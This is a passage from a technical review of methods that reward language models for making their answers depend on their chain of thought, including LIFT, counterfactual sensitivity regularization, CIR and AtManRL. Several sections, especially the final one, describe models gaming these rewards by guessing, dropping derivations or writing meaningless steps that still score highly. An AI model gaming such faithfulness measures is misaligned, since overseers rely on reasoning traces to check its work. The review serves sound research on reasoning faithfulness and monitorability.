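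The size of the gain looks different when it is converted to probabilities. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.95 after the full chain and every cut produces the average drop. For Mistral on GSM8K, the answer's probability after a cut would then be about 0.018 for the comparison model and 0.005 for the LIFT model, both close to zero. The bounded measure that Yu and colleagues use for causal importance would rise only from 0.55 to 0.58. On StrategyQA, where the gain in nats is much smaller, the probability would be 0.77 for the comparison model and 0.50 for the LIFT model. Because the questions are yes-or-no, the comparison model would still clearly favour the original answer, while the LIFT model would be guessing. These conversions are rough, since real drops vary from cut to cut, but they suggest that LIFT mattered more on StrategyQA than the gain in nats indicates.

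A large truncation drop does not show that each step matters. In the four worked examples in the published prompt for writing chains, the early steps mostly restate the question or recall a formula, and the last step reaches the conclusion. The prompt also labels each answer as coming from that last step. In a chain written this way, every truncation removes the conclusion, so the average drop can be large even if the earlier steps contribute nothing.

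Researchers disagree about how well truncation identifies faithful chains. *CASE* uses it as one of its two main tests, citing an earlier comparison that ranked it among the most reliable. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured how well several tests agreed with its own labels of which chains are faithful. It used Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, truncation scored −0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B, both worse than chance, while error insertion scored 0.12 and 0.22. Truncation scored higher than error insertion for only one of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

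The comparison model raises a more serious doubt about LIFT's result. The researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on 3,000 questions with final answers and no reasoning, rather than the original model, and prompted it to write a chain for the test. This fine-tuning could have strengthened the model's direct path from question to answer and made its early answers more confident. Part of the difference in the table might then come from the comparison model relying less on its reasoning than the original did.

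Fine-tuning on reasoning can also raise truncation scores by itself, regardless of how the chains are scored. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on selected chains for OpenBookQA, its truncation score rose by 0.048 to 0.063 whichever of their four text-based tests they used to select the chains, including error insertion, which had no such effect under DPO. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 0.021 to 0.043, and selecting chains by error insertion raised it more than selecting them by truncation. Gemma-3-4B's score hardly changed.

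FRODO's results suggest the same, since ordinary fine-tuning on chains accounted for most of its improvement. To find out what the irrelevant facts contribute, one could fine-tune the same models on their own unaltered chains and correct answers, with the same number of examples and the same KL penalty, and compare the truncation drops.

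## Can a penalty for unchanged answers make models sensitive to errors in their reasoning?

*FRIT* and *LIFT* change which texts a model learns from. Counterfactual sensitivity regularization instead uses the loss term described earlier, which penalises the model if its answer probabilities stay the same after an edit breaks a step in the chain. The method first appeared in September 2025 in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), and a much longer second version followed later that month. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) retitled the work *Causal Consistency Regularization* when they revised it in January 2026. The reported gains are very large, but the versions are not always consistent.

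### Breaking a step

In the first version, a simple text search finds the operators in a chain and swaps one at random. On GSM8K it swaps plus with minus, or multiplication with division. On PrOntoQA it swaps "is" with "is not", and in Blocks World, a set of planning puzzles, "pickup" with "putdown". The rest of the chain stays the same, including results that no longer follow, so this is a static intervention. The search found an operator to swap in 85% to 95% of chains, and the rest received only the ordinary training loss.

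The second version replaces the random swap with a small transformer, the editor, which learns to make one or more changes. A separate program, the verifier, must accept the original chain and reject the edited one. Requiring it to accept the original screens out chains that were already broken, which the researchers estimate make up 8% to 12% of training examples. For logic problems, the verifier checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules. For code, an edit counts only if it makes the program fail at least one of its tests.

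The editor's reward is the change in the model's answer probabilities minus a penalty for long edits, so the editor learns to find edits that already affect those probabilities. Rewarding it for valid edits that leave the answer unchanged would make more sense for exposing steps that the model ignores.

### The loss on one problem

In one of the paper's examples, Sarah has 12 apples and gives away 4. The edit changes "12 − 4 = 8" to "12 + 4 = 8". As in Maya's problem, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 after the intact chain. The table shows the total loss (0.05 minus λ times the KL divergence) and, for comparison, the Jensen-Shannon divergence for different probabilities of 8 after the edited chain.

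| Probability of 8 after the edit | KL divergence | Total loss, λ = 0.1 | Total loss, λ = 0.5 | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.99 | −0.15 | −0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 4.18 | −0.37 | −2.04 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 8.55 | −0.80 | −4.22 | 0.59 |

Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.10 changes the model's answer and adds 1.99 to the divergence, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds more than twice as much without changing the answer. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the first change would add 0.43 and the second about 0.03. A large λ can therefore direct most of the training at answers that have already changed. It can also make answers after intact chains worse, because the same parameters produce the answers after both intact and altered chains, and the two chains may differ by a single token.

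The researchers smooth probabilities close to zero, which in practice caps the KL term. The cap can still be high, since a minimum probability of one in a million would allow a divergence of about 13.

Their results for different weights fit this explanation. The table shows what they call counterfactual outcome sensitivity, the percentage of originally correct answers that changed after an edit.

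| λ | GSM8K (%) | HotpotQA (%) | ProofWriter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.2 | 42.8 | 41.3 |
| 0.3 | 78.3 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| 0.5 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 82.8 |
| 0.8 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| 1.0 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 76.3 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and ProofWriter contains logic problems. On all three datasets, sensitivity peaks at λ = 0.6 and then falls, even though a larger λ puts more emphasis on sensitivity.

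Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is bounded, did not improve the results at the standard weight of 0.5, where it gave 83.7% on GSM8K. *Two more methods for consistency training* also uses Jensen-Shannon, partly because it is bounded, but for the opposite purpose of making a model's attention patterns similar with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

How the training was implemented is less clear. Both September versions state that there is no need to store intermediate activations from the pass over the edited chain. Unless the software recomputes them, no gradient can flow through that pass, and the loss can directly change only the answer after the intact chain. Training this way would not teach the model to respond to edits. The second version reports a 92.5% overhead for the full method, which is about what a second pass with gradients would add, so the method probably trained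 on both chains. The first version reported an overhead of only 15% to 20%, which is too low for a second pass with gradients.

For most of its results, the second version uses the variant that needs less compute. The formula for this variant measures the divergence at the answer, but the published code averages it over the last 30% of the operators and numbers in the chain.

### Large gains on arithmetic and logic

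On GSM8K, Llama-2-13B changed 22.4% of its correct answers after an edit to the reasoning when trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and 85.1% when trained with the regularizer, which lowered accuracy by about a point. Training with a process reward model, which scores the correctness of individual steps, gave 52.3%. The regularizer's result would be strong for a method that needs no human labels for the steps.

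Two or three edits per chain worked slightly better than one. On GSM8K, sensitivity was 82.3% with one edit, 85.1% with two and 81.6% with five or more, but these differences are within the stated uncertainties.

The researchers also had the software misidentify some operators. Sensitivity fell to 79.4% when the software got 20% wrong and to 58.3% when it got half wrong. The method evidently tolerates some bad edits, which matters outside arithmetic, where operators are harder to identify.

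### The same score from a different method

The first version also reported 85.1% for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K, although it trained the model differently:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | one random swap | learned, often several |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Parameters trained | no restriction mentioned | small added matrices (LoRA) |
| Sensitivity after ordinary fine-tuning (%) | 15.7 | 22.4 |
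| Sensitivity with the regularizer (%) | 85.1 | 85.1 |

The accuracy with the regularizer is also the same to one decimal place. The second version probably carried over old results, although two different training runs could produce the same pair of numbers by chance. In the second version's experiment on the number of edits, a single edit gives 82.3%, whereas the first version reported 85.1%.

The changed baseline also affects one of the first version's conclusions. Shihab and colleagues originally reported 21.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.7% for the larger one, and argued that increasing a model's size does not make it depend more on its reasoning. With the later figure of 22.4%, the larger model would score slightly higher than the smaller one.

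Akter and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 70 percentage points over standard fine-tuning and process supervision. In the first version, the gap reached 69.4 points for standard fine-tuning but only about 33 for process supervision (fine-tuning on correct steps written by people). In the third version, they also drop planning from the list of main tasks, add code generation and multi-document questions, and claim 94.2% to 96.7% success in transferring the method between model families.

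The work appears to have no public reviews, and the regularizer showed no benefit in a small comparison outside the paper. Without an independent replication, the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is still plausible that the method greatly increases sensitivity to edits, because the loss directly rewards it.

### Sensitive to errors or to any change?

A model could score 100% on sensitivity by changing its answer after any change to the chain. To check for this, Shihab and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning and measured how often the answer stayed the same. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B's answer changed instead, so that readers can compare this with the effect of an operator swap.

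| Dataset | Training | Changed after operator swap (%) | Changed after paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Standard fine-tuning | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| GSM8K | Process supervision | 55.7 | 14.6 |
| GSM8K | Regularizer | 88.6 | 7.5 |
| PrOntoQA | Standard fine-tuning | 24.8 | 19.9 |
| PrOntoQA | Process supervision | 61.2 | 11.7 |
| PrOntoQA | Regularizer | 91.4 | 5.7 |
| Blocks World | Standard fine-tuning | 18.1 | 24.5 |
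| Blocks World | Process supervision | 49.5 | 17.9 |
| Blocks World | Regularizer | 82.3 | 9.2 |

After standard fine-tuning, swapping an operator changed the answer about as often as a harmless paraphrase did, so the baseline sensitivity of around 20% may be mostly instability. With the regularizer, operator swaps had a much larger effect than paraphrases, which is strong evidence that the model doesn't simply react to any change. Answers also became more stable under paraphrase, which is odd because nothing in the loss rewards stability.

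As further evidence, the researchers report that on GSM8K the trained model changed its answer in 91.2% of cases after a swap between multiplication and division, and in 85.7% after a swap between addition and subtraction. They take this difference to mean that the model learned more than "always change the answer when an operator changes". But the difference is small, and a model that had learned a crude rule could also detect some swaps more reliably than others.

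Types of edits absent from training changed 64% to 76% of answers. The effect therefore extends to new types of edits, but is roughly 10 to 20 percentage points smaller than for those used in training.

None of these tests rules out a model that only checks whether the equations balance. Such a model could work out Sarah's answer directly from the question, detect that 12 + 4 is not 8, and then give any answer other than 8. It would change its answer after operator swaps, keep it after paraphrases, and probably change it after many new kinds of error, even though its written reasoning played no part in the original answer.

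One way to tell the difference would be to make the false step consistent. If the chain ended at "12 + 4 = 16", every equation would balance. A model that followed its reasoning would answer 16, while the balance checker would find nothing wrong and answer 8. This test would not settle whether a model should answer 16. Recording the new answers would also help, because the sensitivity score in the first version counts any change equally, whether the new answer is 28, 0 or gibberish.

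### What the theorems assume

The second version adds two theorems. One states that, on average, a suitable edit changes the answer probabilities at least as much as deleting any chosen set of words from the chain, or keeping only those words. If this were true, edits would be a better test of dependence than deletion. The theorem assumes that:

- the edited words directly cause the answer;
- the other words in the chain do not depend on the edited ones;
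- the edit contradicts the smallest part of the chain that is enough to determine the answer, and leaves the rest unchanged.

The theorem's first assumption is what the training is supposed to achieve, so the theorem does not apply to a model that ignores its reasoning. The second assumption is false for ordinary chains of thought, because the model writes each token after reading the earlier ones. A test can avoid this problem by holding the later text fixed.

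The conclusion does not follow even if all three assumptions hold, because the proof gives the required inequality without deriving it. Suppose the edit to Sarah's chain lowers the probability of 8 from 0.95 to 0.90, and deleting the whole chain lowers it to 0.30. The edited operator influences the answer, but the divergence is only 0.02 for the edit and 0.96 for the deletion.

The other theorem concerns shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from keywords in the question. It guarantees that the model will come to rely on its reasoning much more than on a shortcut if the edits don't affect the shortcut, the edits cover more than half of the reasoning operators, and λ is large enough.

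Contrary to the proof, the KL term does discourage the shortcut, so the method is better than the proof suggests. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.88 after the intact chain and 0.12 after the edited one, for a divergence of 1.52. A shortcut that favours the answer in both cases might raise these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.73. The divergence would then fall to 0.28, which the loss penalises. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will abandon the shortcut, since it can keep using it for intact chains and respond differently to broken ones.

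The paper's own failure analysis also conflicts with the guarantee. In the most common type of failure, which made up 32.1% of 2,847 failures, the model still relied on a shortcut. These failures occurred mainly in mathematics and code, where operators are easiest to identify.

The researchers tested how far the assumptions hold in practice by building arithmetic problems with known dependencies between steps and checking whether their edits targeted operators that affect the answer. A separate table gives the corresponding figures for several subject areas.

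| Edits that target a causal operator (%) | Constructed problems | Subject area | Sensitivity in that area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2 | linear chains | simple arithmetic | 85.1 |
| 87.6 | trees | multistep mathematics | 82.3 |
| 78.3 | graphs with confounders | logical reasoning | 75.8 |
| 65.1 | complex dependencies | clinical text | 67.3 |
| 52.4 | not tested | open narrative | 48.9 |

The first four percentages are the same in both tables, although one table covers constructed arithmetic and the other includes logic and clinical text. The researchers seem to have reused the arithmetic results as estimates for the subject areas, in which case they did not measure clinical text separately.

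They also list how often particular assumptions fail. In 22.3% of cases, the edits targeted an operator with no causal role, and in 15.7% they missed a dependency. In 18.9%, the chain had a redundant route to the answer, and in 12.4% something else influenced both the step and the answer. All the assumptions hold in 31% of cases if these problems never occur together, and in 78% if they overlap as much as possible.

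### From operators to ordinary language

Arithmetic and formal logic suit this method because operators are easy to find, swapping one has a definite effect, and a program can check that the edited chain is invalid. Code has similar advantages, but ordinary language usually has none of them. For example, replacing "because" with "although" may ruin an argument or make no difference to the conclusion.

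The first version includes a pilot on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. The researchers replaced verbs with their opposites, so that "a woman enters a room" became "a woman exits a room", and penalised the model if it kept the same continuation. The share of answers that changed rose from 12.1% to 37.5%.

The verbs in this pilot were in the description given to the model, not in a chain of thought, so the pilot does not test whether the answer depends on reasoning. It shows that the training made the model more sensitive to its input. If that strengthened either path to the answer, it would be the direct path from the question rather than the path through the reasoning. An unchanged answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the same continuation may be the most sensible one whether the woman enters or exits.

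The second version extends the idea to conversations and stories. Its operators include "happy" and "sad", "I agree" and "I disagree", and connecting words such as "then" and "because". Sensitivity rose from 28.4% to 41.7% on PersonaChat, a set of conversations, and from 24.1% to 36.8% on ROCStories, a set of short stories. These gains of about 13 points are far smaller than those on arithmetic. For conversations, the verifier was a language model that scored consistency, so it could also be wrong about which edits mattered.

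The researchers also prompted GPT-4 and Claude in a similar way, without any training, and sensitivity rose by 12 to 18 points on tasks that included legal analysis, financial planning and ethics. Part of the score therefore depends on how a model interprets the task. A model tends to follow an altered step if it treats the supplied reasoning as something to continue, but tends to reject the step if it treats the reasoning as something to check. For open-ended text, this makes it hard to tell how much of a gain from training reflects a lasting change in how the model uses its own reasoning.

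## What happens when dependence on the reasoning is rewarded in reinforcement learning?

The counterfactual sensitivity loss trains a model on chains that someone has already edited. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains, and the trainer can add a bonus for those that influence the answer most. Yu and colleagues did this with CIR and SR, the two scores they had used to study training with outcome rewards alone. Several other groups published related methods in 2026.

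### What CIR measures

For a chain of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer if the model has to answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. Cutting the chain at every token would make training slow, so Yu and colleagues cut it at every tenth percentile.

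Suppose the ten cuts come at every 10% of the chain, from 0% to 90%, and the full chain gives the answer a probability of 1. A cut contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if it lowers that probability to 0, and nothing if the probability stays at 1.

| Probability of the answer at the ten cuts | Calculation | CIR (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every cut | 0 | 0 |
| rises steadily: 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | average of ten different values | 0.29 |
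| jumps from 0 to 1 halfway | (5 × 0.69 + 5 × 0) / 10 | 0.35 |
| 0 at every cut, 1 only at the end | (10 × 0.69) / 10 | 0.69 |

The last three chains all take the answer from impossible to certain, but their scores differ by more than a factor of two. CIR is highest when the answer stays unpredictable until the end, and the chain that makes steady progress scores lowest of the three. (The formula also counts the full chain as its final point, which always contributes zero. If that is one of the ten points, the last score is 0.62.)

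### CIR and SR as bonuses

For SR, the second model is GPT-4o-mini. A chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer whether or not it sees the question, and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would give a 1 to a chain so vague that GPT-4o-mini finds no answer in either case. In practice vague chains scored close to zero, so either the software treats such cases as failures or GPT-4o-mini solves the problem itself when it sees the question.

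The reward for each response is

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

and of the weights they tried, 1.0 gave the best balance for both. With SR, they sampled four responses per question instead of eight to save on calls to GPT-4o-mini.

At this weight, the CIR bonus is at most 0.69, so it can't make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, seven have a CIR of 0.05 and one has a CIR of 0.15. The outcome reward is the same for all eight. With the bonus, the last response has an advantage of about 2.6, which is more than the 1.7 that a correct response had in the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight. The bonus therefore determines most of what the model learns on tasks it almost never solves.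 Yu, Chen and colleagues later compared CIR with their reordering reward and found harmful side effects, but they gave the bonus only to correct responses, so they tested a somewhat different reward.

Each bonus raised its own score above that of the run with outcome rewards alone, while final accuracy stayed about the same. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, since a model trained on a score should get better at that score. Each bonus also generally raised the *other* score, which is more informative because truncating a chain and asking another model to follow it are quite different tests. Writing out intermediate results could raise both scores, since the model can use those results and a reader can check them. In the training runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, longer chains also tended to score higher on both measures, with correlations of 0.70 for CIR and 0.59 for SR.

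Yu and colleagues worried that a model could raise SR by copying the question into its chain. GPT-4o-mini's input would then include the question both times, so its two answers would probably match. To address this, they devised a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question from the chain before the test. The bonuses raised this stricter score too, so copying the question can't explain the whole gain.

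A language model also judged the chains. Both bonuses made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but the wording was less varied than in chains from models that had first been shown expert solutions.

The printed samples are less encouraging. On a matrix puzzle, the model trained with outcome rewards listed only the operations it would perform, while the CIR-trained model wrote out the matrix after each one. But on a task to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, the CIR-trained model introduced two lists, filled them with numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, and ended with "The answer is: 557." Nothing before that sentence leads to 557, so that answer would probably be very unlikely if the chain were cut anywhere earlier. The chain would then score close to the maximum CIR without containing any useful reasoning.

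The SR samples are mixed as well. On the same swapping task, the model found that two patterns needed ten swaps each and concluded that the answer was −1 because the two counts were equal. On a small sudoku, it still only restated the rules. These are single examples, but they show that concrete steps can be meaningless or wrong.

### A reward for every changed answer

Basu and Chakraborty propose a simpler bonus called Contrastive Step Reinforcement. During reinforcement learning, the software drops a random step from the model's chain and has the model answer again. The model gets a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it doesn't. Another pass uses a shuffled chain, so the method needs two extra passes per example but no second model.

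The method leaves the later steps unchanged, so it has the usual weakness of static interventions. It penalizes the model for a step the model needed if the model can still copy the answer from a later one.

A second version adds a constraint meant to keep training from weakening dependence. It uses the quantity

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_{\text{dropped}})\big]$$

which is the average divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the full chain and with one step missing. If an update would push $V$ below a minimum, the software changes the update so that $V$ stays above it. Basu and Chakraborty call $V$ a Lyapunov function, after the functions that control theorists use to prove that a system is stable, and describe the constraint as a formal safety certificate.

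The paper sets the minimum KL divergence at −0.05. A KL divergence can't be negative, so no update could violate this constraint. The paper reports that the constraint never intervened in 50 training steps and takes this as a sign that the method preserves reasoning, but the same would have happened whatever the model had learned.

$V$ stayed at 0.0000035, which is evidence against the method. For an answer with a probability of 0.95, a divergence that small means that dropping a step changes the probability by about 0.0006. By Basu and Chakraborty's own measure, the model's answers hardly depended on individual steps, even during training that was meant to increase this dependence.

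The test used 200 GSM8K problems, one pass through the data and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison included FARL, which combines reinforcement learning with unlearning to discourage a model from recalling memorized answers.

| Method | Training signal | Average reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | correctness | −0.343 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity regularization | KL divergence | −0.343 | 6.9 |
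| FARL | correctness and unlearning | −0.331 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive Step Reinforcement | changed answers | −0.141 | 4.8 |
| The same with the constraint | changed answers | −0.129 | 5.2 |

Basu and Chakraborty say that the average reward measures task performance, but they also cite it as confirmation that training can directly optimise dependence on individual steps. That would make sense only if the reward included the bonus for changed answers, in which case the comparison is uninformative because the first three methods did not train for that bonus. If the reward excludes the bonus, it measures correctness rather than dependence. They did not measure step necessity after training, and they acknowledge that this still needs to be done, with larger models.

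The table is also poor evidence against counterfactual sensitivity regularization. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps, whereas the original method changes operators. The KL divergence between two almost identical distributions also has almost no gradient. If removing a step barely changed this model's answers, the regularizer would have had little effect on training, which may be why the reward with it matches GRPO's to three decimal places.

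### Finding the tokens that matter with an attention mask

Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, leave the text alone and change how much the model can draw on it. When a transformer processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much information it takes from there. The weights come from scores that a function called softmax converts into positive numbers adding up to 1. AtManRL adds a mask to these scores:

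$$\text{attention} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + H\right)$$

where the first term contains the model's ordinary scores and $H$ is the mask. The mask affects attention to the reasoning only, not to the question or the answer.

Every entry of the mask starts at −0.4, and the software multiplies it by 10 before adding it to the attention scores. This cuts the attention each reasoning token receives to about 2% of its normal size, before softmax rescales the weights. The software then adjusts the mask for 200 steps, with the model frozen, to make the answer probable again. If the model needs a token to produce the answer, that token's mask entries should move back toward zero, while entries for filler can stay where they are.

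The published reward formula seems to have the wrong sign. It divides each mask entry by −0.4 and averages the results, so a token that stays suppressed counts as 1 and a fully restored token counts as 0. The reward is therefore highest when the model can recover its answer without the reasoning. Höth and colleagues describe the opposite, a reward that increases with how strongly the reasoning tokens have to be restored. Their results suggest that their code implements the reward they describe. Under the published formula, filler would raise the average, so the model should have learned to write more of it, but it wrote much less.

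They added this reward to an outcome reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO. As a baseline, they trained the same model on the outcome reward alone. They tested both models on 1,000 problems from each dataset.

| | GSM8K: baseline | GSM8K: AtManRL | MMLU: baseline | MMLU: AtManRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per chain | 186.6 | 104.4 | 240.0 | 129.5 |
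| Numbers (% of tokens) | 11.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Common words such as "the" (%) | 28.8 | 21.6 | 38.5 | 37.5 |
| Symbols (%) | 5.9 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solved in at least one of four attempts (%) | 90.0 | 89.6 | 78.5 | 78.6 |

Chains became 44% shorter on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU. Höth and colleagues conclude that the model kept the tokens that carry information and dropped the rest. This is plausible for GSM8K. Multiplying each word type's share of the chain by the chain length gives a drop from about 54 common words per chain to 23, but only from 21 numbers to 18. On MMLU, the mix of words hardly changed, so the model seems to have dropped whole sentences, and it is less clear that these were filler.

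We would also expect shorter chains because the reward averages over tokens, whether or not the answer depends more on the reasoning. If four of ten tokens matter, the score is 0.4 under the intended reading. If the model then drops five of the other six, the score doubles to 0.8, although the answer still depends on the same four tokens.

Höth and colleagues treat the reasoning tokens' influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, and leave testing for faithfulness to future work. Truncating both models' chains of thought would be an easy first check, because it doesn't involve the mask.

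### A bonus that made no difference

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested whether a bonus for dependence actually increases it, and found that it didn't. Their task was to decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given point in a group conversation or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and the reward

$$r = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

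where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after cutting the reasoning partway.

The untrained model scored 0.536, the model trained for correctness 0.520 and the model trained with the bonus 0.549 on a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. These differences are smaller than those between repeated runs with the same reward. The bonus also failed to increase dependence on the reasoning, which was its purpose.

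Mendi and Bent blame the raw truncation test, which greatly overstated how much the content of the reasoning influenced the decision. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Cutting the reasoning short pushes the model back toward always speaking, so the decision can change regardless of what the reasoning contained. When they replaced the missing part with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. The content did have some influence, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back toward those the model made after reasoning in full.

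This explains why a model could earn the bonus without relying more on what it wrote, but not why the measured dependence failed to rise. That probably happened because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If truncation changes the decision for nearly every correct response, those responses all earn 1.3 and none has an advantage over the others. Mendi and Bent similarly point out that the model learns nothing from a group in which every response makes the same wrong decision.

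CIR also lacks a filler control, so part of any gain could come from the model learning to answer badly whenever its reasoning stops early. This control would be easy to add to the other methods.

### Giving influential tokens more credit

Other groups use the same kind of measurement to decide which tokens should get credit for a correct answer. Training then acts more strongly on the parts of the response that affected the answer, but it does not reward the response for depending on its reasoning. Li, Bai and colleagues used a similar method to shorten chains.

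*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) replaces up to ten spans of a response with padding, one at a time, and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. The span with the largest fall gets a weight of 4, and the span with the smallest gets 0.5. In Maya's chain, removing the first line lowers the log-probability by 0.02 and removing the second lowers it by 0.46, so the second line would get eight times as much credit, even though it builds on the first. Because the weights are relative, the gap in credit would be just as large if the two effects were almost equal.

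The method still raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 to 1.1 points in three small models. Random weights made little difference on average, and reversing the weights lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points. With three runs per setting, only one of the three final gains was statistically significant, but the results with reversed weights suggest that the measurements contain useful information.

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) assign credit to individual tokens according to their effect on the final answer. They replace each token with padding and measure the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after. They then shift credit toward the tokens with the largest effects, keeping the total the same. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks were about two points higher than with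 ordinary GRPO. A version that needs less compute adds a little noise to all the reasoning tokens and estimates every token's influence from one backward pass, with nearly the same gains.

They also checked their static scores by replacing a token with the model's second choice, letting the model continue, and recording whether a correct answer became wrong. Tokens whose replacement had this effect ranked higher by the static scores than by the model's uncertainty about each token, which other methods use to assign credit. This supports static edits as a rough guide to which tokens matter. However, neither group tested whether answers depended more on the reasoning after training, and the gains in accuracy don't show that they did.

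### Rewarding information and disclosure

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a reward that requires no edits to the chain. It is based on the conditional mutual information $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which measures how much information the chain $Z$ gives about the output $O$ beyond what the prompt $X$ gives. This quantity is zero exactly when the output is independent of the chain given the prompt, which is how Yu and colleagues define no dependence.

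The comparison is in effect with other chains the model might have written, so its answer isn't affected by sentences it didn't write or by chains that end abruptly. But a chain that only states its conclusion could be as informative as one that works it out.

The reward is capped because a model could otherwise raise its average reward by making informative chains more informative while leaving the uninformative ones alone. The reward also applies only to the reasoning tokens, while a separate penalty keeps the outputs close to those of the original model. This should make it harder for the model to earn the reward by changing its answers instead of its reasoning.

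In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, researchers insert random words or a user's opinion into the prompt and reward explanations that mention the insertions that affected the model's decision. Scores on a correlation-based measure of such disclosure rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks the models had not trained on. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Training Llama-3.1-8B only on random adverbs made it somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions did not help with adverbs. Qwen3-8B showed no such transfer.

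## Can the score rise without better use of the reasoning?

Every reward for dependence compares a model's answers before and after an intervention. A model can therefore score higher by doing worse after the intervention, without relying more on its reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues looked for such side effects in October 2026, when they compared their reordering reward with older ones.

They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym. One asks how many siblings, friends or colleagues someone has, and the other is a number grid with given row and column sums. One copy of the model trained on the outcome reward alone. Other copies also received a bonus for correct responses, based on one of the dependence scores. The table shows how long their chains were on five kinds of puzzle that were not in the training data.

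| Training | Mean tokens | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,331 | 736 |
| Outcome reward | 1,890 | 972 |
| Outcome reward and early answering | 350 | 286 |
| Outcome reward and CIR | 316 | 264 |
| Outcome reward and error insertion | 754 | 645 |
| Outcome reward and reordering | 1,762 | 822 |

The early-answering and CIR bonuses also lowered the share of steps that a language model judged informative, from 52% after training on outcomes alone to 41% and 31% respectively. Only 27% of chains with the early-answering bonus and 30% with the CIR bonus explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% with the reordering bonus.

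### Guesses and late answers

The early-answering test cuts the chain at five points, from 0% to 80% of the way through its steps, and the bonus is the share of cuts that change the model's answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn to leave useful information out of their chains. The answer then becomes a guess, which is likely to change wherever the chain is cut.

Suppose a puzzle has ten equally likely answers. A model that guesses afresh after each cut changes its answer 90% of the time, for an average bonus of 0.9. A model that works out the answer halfway through changes it at only three of the five cuts, for a bonus of 0.6. A correct guess then scores 1.9 in total, and a correct answer reached by reasoning scores 1.6. Guessing gives a higher average score only if it is right at least 84% as often as reasoning, which is most likely on puzzles that the model can hardly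 solve. The untrained model solved 2% of the training puzzles, so it would have lost little by guessing at first.

This explanation doesn't work for CIR, which measures the probability of the original answer. If that probability is 0.1 after every cut and after the full chain, CIR is zero. A high score requires the answer to become probable only near the end of the chain.

A model can raise its CIR by leaving out everything that follows the answer. Suppose it finds the answer at token 300 of a 1,890-token chain and spends the rest checking it. Only two of the ten cuts come before the answer, so CIR is at most 0.14. If the model stops at token 316, all ten cuts come before the answer and CIR can reach 0.69. The maximum is about five times as high, although the model used the same reasoning to find the answer. But dropping the checks would not explain why so few chains derived the answer. Some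 chains probably just asserted it at the end, like the one that ended in "557" after a list of meaningless numbers.

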